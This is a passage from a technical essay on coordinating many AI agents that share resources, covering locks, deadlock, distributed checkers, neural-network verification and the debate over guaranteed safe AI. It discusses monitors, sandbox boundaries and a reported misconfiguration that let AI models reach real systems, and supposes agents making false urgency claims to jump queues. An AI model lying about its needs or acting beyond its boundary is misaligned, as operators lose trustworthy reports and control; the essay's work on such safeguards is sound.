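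Komenda and Masopust, in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control*, describe a case closer to the two agents. Each local supervisor observes only some events, and together the supervisors must obey a rule and always leave the agents a way to finish. It is undecidable whether such supervisors exist. Miao, Komenda and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, studied two conditions that designers use to break such problems into parts, and found that checking them is undecidable even with only five kinds of event.

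Neither a faster computer nor a more capable AI system can remove this limit. But a designer needs only one system that works, not a method for every system, and can choose one that provides better information. In the example, a shared counter that numbers every read and write would show which came first. Komenda and Masopust note that some control problems have no solution unless the supervisors communicate. ZipperGen's control messages serve a similar purpose.

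### How many agents a central checker can serve

A central checker avoids the problem of scattered information, but it must handle one admission at a time. If each admission takes c seconds, the checker can admit at most 1/c actions per second. If each agent proposes an action every τ seconds, it can keep up with at most

τ / c

agents. This is the T/h limit for locks, with the checker in place of the lock. The table applies it to some illustrative values.

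| Time per admission | Actions per second | Language-model agents, one action every 10 s | Vehicles, one action every 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 10 milliseconds | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

A central checker should need no more than ten milliseconds to look up a rule and save the decision to disk, so it could handle 100 calls per second. That is enough for far more language-model agents than most teams run. Cursor's system made about 1,000 commits per hour. Even if each commit took 100 tool calls, the checker would receive only about 28 calls per second.

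Queues grow as the checker approaches its limit. If requests arrive at random and ρ is the share of capacity in use, the average wait is

c × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

With c = 10 milliseconds, the wait is 45 milliseconds at 90% of capacity and about half a second at 99%. A half-second wait matters little to an agent that thinks for ten seconds, but it could be disastrous for a vehicle.

With language models, the checker could realistically become as slow as in the two-second row if it asked another model to judge each action, or if it waited for each tool call to finish before considering the next. Gu and Zhu's proof requires that no outside event occur between an action's admission and its effect. The checker should therefore hold back only actions that could conflict with the one running and continue to admit the rest.

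### Executing joint actions without a centre

If a central checker fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. It may also be impossible to agree on one if the resources belong to different companies. Bonakdarpour, Bozga and colleagues, in *A Framework for Automated Distributed Implementation of Component-based Models*, show how to replace BIP's central engine with processes that exchange messages. The method works as follows:

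1. **Offer.** Each component announces which ports are ready. It attaches a number that rises each time it takes part in an interaction.
2. **Selection.** Each interaction belongs to one manager process, which collects offers until all the components it needs are ready.
3. **Reservation.** If the interaction competes with one that belongs to another manager, the manager asks a reservation layer for permission and passes on the components' numbers.
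4. **Execution.** If the answer is yes, the manager tells the components to proceed. They do their own work in parallel and then make new offers.

For each component i, the reservation layer stores Nᵢ, the number from the last offer it granted. It grants a new request only if nᵢ > Nᵢ for every component involved, and then sets each Nᵢ to nᵢ. Suppose the stored number for R is 4, and R makes offer number 5 to two managers, one for "A takes R" and one for "B takes R". If the request from A's manager arrives first, the layer grants it and stores 5. It then rejects the request from B's manager because 5 is not greater than 5. This comparison works like the version check in optimistic concurrency control.

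The reservation layer can be a single process, a set of processes that pass a token around a ring, or a set of processes that run a dining philosophers algorithm, in which competing interactions share forks. Bonakdarpour and colleagues proved that if messages arrive reliably, every run of the distributed system is also a run of the original BIP model.

The best number of managers depends on how long messages take compared with the work. Bonakdarpour and colleagues simulated 25 processes on a 5 × 5 grid:

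| Time per interaction | Message delay to the reservation layer | Fastest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | None | 25 managers |
| 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 central manager |
| 100 ms | 10 ms | 5 managers, except with a token ring |

They also measured real sorting programs. Sorting 1,000 items took 0.02 seconds in one process and 0.27 seconds in six, because sending messages took longer than the sorting. For 100,000 items, six processes cut the time from 178 to 49 seconds, about as long as a hand-written program took.

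A delay of 10 milliseconds is tiny for language-model agents, whose inference takes seconds. Distributing the checks would therefore barely slow these agents, but it wouldn't speed them up much either unless the central checker was overloaded. Tolerating failures and accommodating separate ownership are better reasons to distribute.

The number of messages depends on the protocol. Ben-Hafaiedh and colleagues compared their protocol with an older one, α-core, on a small system in which three processes compete to interact in pairs. For 100 executions, their protocol sent 1,850 messages, compared with 4,969 for α-core. Much of the reduction came from letting the processes negotiate directly instead of adding a coordinator for each interaction.

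Priorities can make negotiation much more expensive, because a process must find out whether a higher-ranked action is possible elsewhere. Suppose a process is ready for I interactions and must ask N_b other negotiators about interaction b. In the worst case, Ben-Hafaiedh and colleagues' protocol needs

4I + 2I × (sum of all N_b)

messages before an interaction can happen. With five interactions and two negotiators to ask about each, that is 20 + 100 = 120 messages, compared with 20 without priorities. If one process takes part in both of the interactions that a priority compares, it can apply the priority itself without extra messages.

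The extra work can still be worthwhile. In *Model-based Implementation of Distributed Systems with Priorities*, Bonakdarpour, Bozga and Quilbeuf tested a simulated jukebox whose priorities included reading a disc before unloading it. With one manager per interaction, adding priorities roughly doubled reads per minute when the reservation layer was central or used dining philosophers. With a token ring, the version without priorities did better. The version with priorities had more competing interactions and ran 70 processes instead of 50.

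### Keeping the calculation small

Gohari and Wonham suggest looking for special structures that make supervisors easier to compute. Several of the rules in earlier sections have such a structure. The proof for resource ordering is the same for any number of agents. A limit of 12 GPU slots needs one monitor place, however many agents share the slots. ZipperGen projects a workflow piece by piece, so it doesn't need to list the agents' joint states. Translating a BIP model takes time proportional to the model's size, according to *Design Studio for Rigorous System Design using Architecture Styles and BIP*, and properties proved for the original still hold after translation.

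A simple order such as "take R before D" usually reduces parallel work, since it rules out some safe states that the computed supervisor allows. The supervisor may be worth computing for a team of two agents, but the simple order is usually the better choice for a hundred.

Local interaction also reduces the number of states to check. If 100 agents with ten states each work in 50 separate pairs, a designer can check 50 × 100 = 5,000 states instead of 10¹⁰⁰. PIBT coordinates thousands of robots partly because each one competes only for nearby cells. But checking each group alone is enough only if the groups are separate or a further rule covers the links between them. For example, among five dining philosophers, two neighbours share only one fork and cannot deadlock by themselves, but all five together can.

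An operator can create this separation by dividing the work. Twenty agents that share everything form 190 pairs that could conflict. Five teams of four, each with its own files and budget, form only 30. If each pair has a 1% chance of a conflict in an hour, the expected number of conflicts per hour falls from 1.9 to 0.3. Conflicts such as the renamed function may still appear when the teams merge their work.

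The table compares the main mechanisms. "Offline" means before the agents start.

| Mechanism | Offline cost | Run-time cost | What must be known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock with lease and fencing | Almost none | Request, renewal and release, plus a check on each access | Which resources agents share |
| Resource order | Numbering the resources | One comparison per request, and repeated work if an agent finds out late what it needs | Everything agents may wait for |
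| Banker's algorithm | None | Up to m × n² comparisons per request | Each agent's maximum |
| Deadlock detection | None | Searching for loops and redoing aborted work | Nothing about agents' future requests |
| Priorities | Checking the ranking for loops | Comparing possible actions, with extra messages if there is no centre | The ranking, or a rule that sets it |
| Projected protocol | Grows with the workflow and the number of agents | Control messages at branches and loops | Who sends what to whom, and who decides |
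| Monitor place | One place per counting rule | Adding and removing marks | Which actions count towards each limit |
| Maximally permissive supervisor | Exponential in agents and rules in the worst case | A table lookup per action, plus refusals | A full model, including uncontrollable events |
| Central shield | Exponential in agents | Communication with every agent at each step | A model of the environment |
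| Local shields with contracts | Often small once someone has found suitable promises | A local lookup at each step | A model and the agents' promises |
| Optimistic transactions | Almost none | Checking everything the agent read, and redoing work after a conflict | How to record reads and delay writes |
| Distributed BIP | Proportional to the size of the model | Messages for offers, reservations and replies | All joint actions and who takes part |

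## Which guarantees depend on the agent's behaviour

These mechanisms also differ in how much they depend on the agents' behaviour. A fenced lock prevents two agents from writing to the repository R at once even if both ignore the rules, but no lock can make an agent finish its work. This difference matters because current methods for verifying neural networks are far from able to prove that a language model always finishes, reports its needs correctly and notices when a change affects its task.

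### What researchers can prove about a neural network

Most of these methods prove properties such as local robustness. An image classifier f is locally robust at an image x if small changes to the pixels never change its answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

There are too many possible images x′ to test, so a verifier calculates bounds instead. Suppose a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term is at most 1, so adding the two bounds proves only that the output is at most 2. The verifier then splits the range at 0. On each half, one term is 0 and the other is at most 1, which completes the proof. Each further split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits may produce about a billion. The leading tools start from tighter bounds and need fewer splits.

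Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well such tools now perform. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state of a bounded space with 2 to 6 dimensions |
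| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's variants get the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for every situation in a given range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the answer |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels, from one to all 150,528, does not change the answer |

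Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers are closer in design to a language model, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Even networks trained to be provably robust often fail verification. One classified 57% of a set of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 35%.

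The tools may improve quickly. Two people built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it settled 3,108 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed in 2025, and the number grew to 11 in 2026.

Formal tools still can't verify a language-model agent, partly because of its size. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for them. Three billion parameters is more than 20 times as many as VGG16 has.

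Another obstacle besides scale is that these verification problems mostly concern one pass through a network, whereas "the agent releases R when it has finished" describes a long run. An agent makes many passes and reads tool results and other agents' messages in between, so a verifier would have to model those too. The sentence classifier does not avoid this obstacle, because the proof does not cover the separate language model that first turns each sentence into numbers.

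Researchers can prove weaker guarantees about language models. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes tools that bound how often a model's output breaks a rule, such as a required format, when its prompts come from a stated distribution. But agents that share a repository keep changing what the others read, so their prompts may not follow that distribution.

### What each guarantee needs from the agent

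Some guarantees hold however the agent behaves, provided the system checks every action. Moon and Varshney replace the model with a procedure that may return any action of the right type, then prove that the software around it produces only permitted effects. They have done this for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. Mutual exclusion can also hold against a hostile agent if R rejects every access without a current fencing token. However, Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover concurrency or timing, so a lock service needs a separate proof that it never grants two requests at once.

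Progress depends on agents finishing their work and releasing what they hold. If agent A holds resource R and runs tests forever, agent B waits for R forever. The lock service can remove this dependence by granting non-renewable leases, each with a time limit L. If n agents take turns, each then waits at most (n − 1)L.

The cost falls on agents that are slow but healthy. Suppose tasks take 10 minutes on average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The limit then cuts off a share e^(−L/10) of healthy runs:

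| Time limit | Healthy runs cut off | Longest wait with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 3.2 hours |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 6.3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 9.5 hours |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 19 hours |

The time limit also weakens the guarantee, because every agent gets R for L minutes but may not finish in that time. A task that needs 70 minutes will never finish under a 60-minute limit unless the agent can save partial work between turns. A forced release may also leave R half edited, so agents should make their changes in a private copy first.

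Other guarantees depend on agents reporting truthfully. The platform can hold an agent to the maximum it declared for the banker's algorithm, but it has no similar maximum to enforce for claims of urgency. An operator can instead audit some of these claims afterwards.

Suppose a false claim gains an agent's owner g, a detected one costs the owner F, and the operator checks a share q of all claims. If a check always reveals a false claim, lying does not pay when

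qF > g, or q > g/F.

If a false claim saves an agent 10 minutes of waiting and an agent caught making one loses 200 minutes of priority, the operator has to check just over 5% of claims to deter false ones. With 1,000 claims a day and six minutes per check, a person would spend about five hours a day checking. The penalty works only if the agent or its owner responds to it. If the false claims are honest mistakes, the operator can use the checks to measure how common they are, but the checks won't stop them.

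Repair after a conflict depends on the agent's judgement, which was poor in 5 of 100 CoAgent trials. Testing the final result is a safeguard that takes less work than restarting the agent after every change, but it catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. In the canary case, the system could check that the canary and `geo` run the same image after both agents have finished, and run agent B again if they don't.

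### Conflicts the model leaves out

A proof about the coordination layer covers only the conflicts its model includes. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, measured how many conflicts a file-based model would miss. They studied pairs of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that AI agents had open at the same time in the same repository.

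Of 715 pairs of pull requests, 167 conflicted when merged. In 79 of these (47.3%), the two agents had changed no files in common, so locks on the files they edited would have let both proceed. This happens because a pull request lists changes from its own starting point, while git compares both branches with their last common ancestor. If one agent's branch started later, it also contains other people's recent changes, which may conflict with the other agent's changes. When the researchers rebuilt both changes from the same starting point, all 48 pairs they could rebuild merged cleanly. The sample deliberately included many pairs from different kinds of agent, so 47.3% is not an estimate for repositories in general.

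Git reports these conflicts, and checking a pair usually takes about 0.02 seconds, but it reports nothing in the case of the renamed function. Subramanian and colleagues did not run builds or tests on the merged programs, so their data do not show how often a clean merge breaks the program. They did find signs that some agents may have been solving the same problem in different files, which file locks also miss. Among 6,945 pairs whose titles suggested nearly the same task, 79.6% had no file in common.

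One remedy is to avoid running related tasks at the same time. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories under different schedules. Handling one pull request at a time removed all file overlaps but typically made the run 167% longer. Delaying only the pull requests that a trained predictor flagged removed about 92% of overlaps and made the run 65% longer. But the predictor looks for shared files, so it could easily miss the renamed function. Handling pull requests one at a time would prevent that conflict because the second agent would start from the renamed version.

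Another remedy is to test the merged program. Twenty open changes form 190 pairs, so testing each pair for five minutes would take almost 16 hours. If the system instead merges the changes one at a time and tests the program before accepting each one, it needs only 20 tests, or 100 minutes. This can catch the call broken by the renamed function, but only after the second agent has finished its work, and only if the build or a test reaches that call.

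### Boundaries in the wrong place

Even a complete formal model is of little use if agents can act outside the boundary it describes. In September 2026, Anthropic described security tests in which a misconfiguration had connected AI models to the internet, so actions meant for a simulation reached real systems.

Moon and Varshney's proof covers the agent framework but not the sandbox, operating system or hardware beneath it. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a user who receives a correct proof about a machine still has no easy way to confirm that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

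An operator can look for gaps in the boundary by running a test program in the agent's place and having it attempt forbidden actions, such as opening an outside connection. Any attempt that succeeds reveals a gap, but a failed attempt shows only that the boundary blocks that particular method.

### Agents with different owners

Agents that belong to different companies may have no common supervisor. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a system of run-time checks that handles conflicts between agents' constraints in one of two ways. Either the designers decide before deployment which constraint takes precedence, or the system escalates the conflict to a person. The agents are not allowed to negotiate a solution in ordinary language, because nobody could audit how they reached it.

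SARC ranks regulatory constraints above contractual ones, and contractual ones above operational ones. An order declared in advance breaks ties. If agent A needs deployment slot D to meet a regulation and agent B needs it to fulfil a contract, A goes first. If the case goes to a person who does not answer in time, SARC refuses the action. This is safe, but an absent reviewer can halt both agents.

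Besanson tested SARC on simulated purchasing, with 1,000 orders per run. No order broke the hard spending rule, as expected when the checks are exact. But each run produced about 160 escalations, which would take about 16 hours to review at Besanson's assumed six minutes each. Besanson also assumed that the checks add 21 milliseconds per step, and did not measure this on a real system.

Besanson leaves open how to govern a market in which some of the agents are outside the organisation's control. Some guarantees still apply there because a resource's owner can control access to it. If one company owns R and another owns D, each can enforce mutual exclusion on its own resource. If A holds R, B holds D and each waits for the other, neither company's wait-for graph contains the whole loop, so neither company detects the deadlock. But if each company limits how long an agent can hold its resource,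 one agent eventually loses its resource and the other can proceed. The limits should vary randomly to avoid livelock. A fixed order for acquiring resources would prevent the deadlock, but the companies would have to agree on it.

Cars may share a road that nobody controls. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) describe guaranteeing anything about one car without assumptions about the others as an "ill-posed" problem. They propose giving each car a profile that states what it assumes about other cars and what it guarantees in return. The profile also ranks the car's rules. In their example, the car ranks an action that is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel above one that is safe, comfortable and courteous. Such profiles can help establish blame for an accident, but they cannot stop a car from breaking its guarantee.

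### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A wider dispute concerns whether formal guarantees can make powerful AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings behave;
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable behaviour;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

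Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testers cannot try every input or future situation, and that AI in critical roles should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Critics see the world model and the specification as the weak points. Dickson argues that a proof applies only to symbols, not to the physical world where the danger lies. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only bugs in the code, not whether the computer's transistors would work or the rover would land. Dickson also argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to prove a new virus harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

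Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that the approach verifies a fixed policy and a fixed model, but an agent that keeps interacting with its environment may settle into harmful behaviour later.

Supporters reply that many useful guarantees are narrower than this. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that one of the original proposals was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require predicting how every sequence would affect the human body. Ammann argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A run-time monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ. In one such design,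 the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. Similarly, each of Bozga and Sifakis's vehicles must always be able to stop within its free space.

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", arguing that supporters point to "well-understood closed domains" when asked whether it is feasible, but to current and near-future AI when asked why it is needed. Hatfield-Dodds also considers a monitor pointless if the guarantee is real. That objection is weak, because the guarantee is only as good as the model, and the monitor is there to detect errors in the model. The demand for a working demonstration is harder to answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct".

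The main public programme in this field, funded by the British research agency ARIA and first directed by Dalrymple, has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity, with physical systems as a later goal. According to ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including systems that contain AI agents. The programme has moved closer to the kind of work its critics accept, though neither stated reason is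 an admission that they were right about world models.

Dickson supports verifying code, and Hatfield-Dodds objects to exaggerated claims about verification rather than to verification itself. Much of resource sharing needs only the kind of verification they accept. The world model for a lock on R can be as small as the variable `owner`, which the lock service sets, so nobody has to simulate or estimate anything. Budgets, approvals and the order of messages are similar. The critics' objections apply when a rule depends on facts outside the system's records, such as how far a car slides on ice, how urgent a fix is, or whether one agent's change undermines another's work.

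The objection in *Epistemic Traps* also has a limited effect here. An agent that changes its behaviour cannot invalidate a proof that covers every action it could propose. But measurements such as CoAgent's error rate or the share of runs that finish within a time limit can become out of date, so operators should repeat them whenever they change the model.

ARIA's new tools may eventually catch some conflicts of meaning. Ammann wants version control where a merge conflict shows which constraint the merge would violate. With a constraint that every call must refer to an existing function, the system could reject the merge with the renamed function. Somebody would still have to write that constraint, and Ammann expects people to put more effort into checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.
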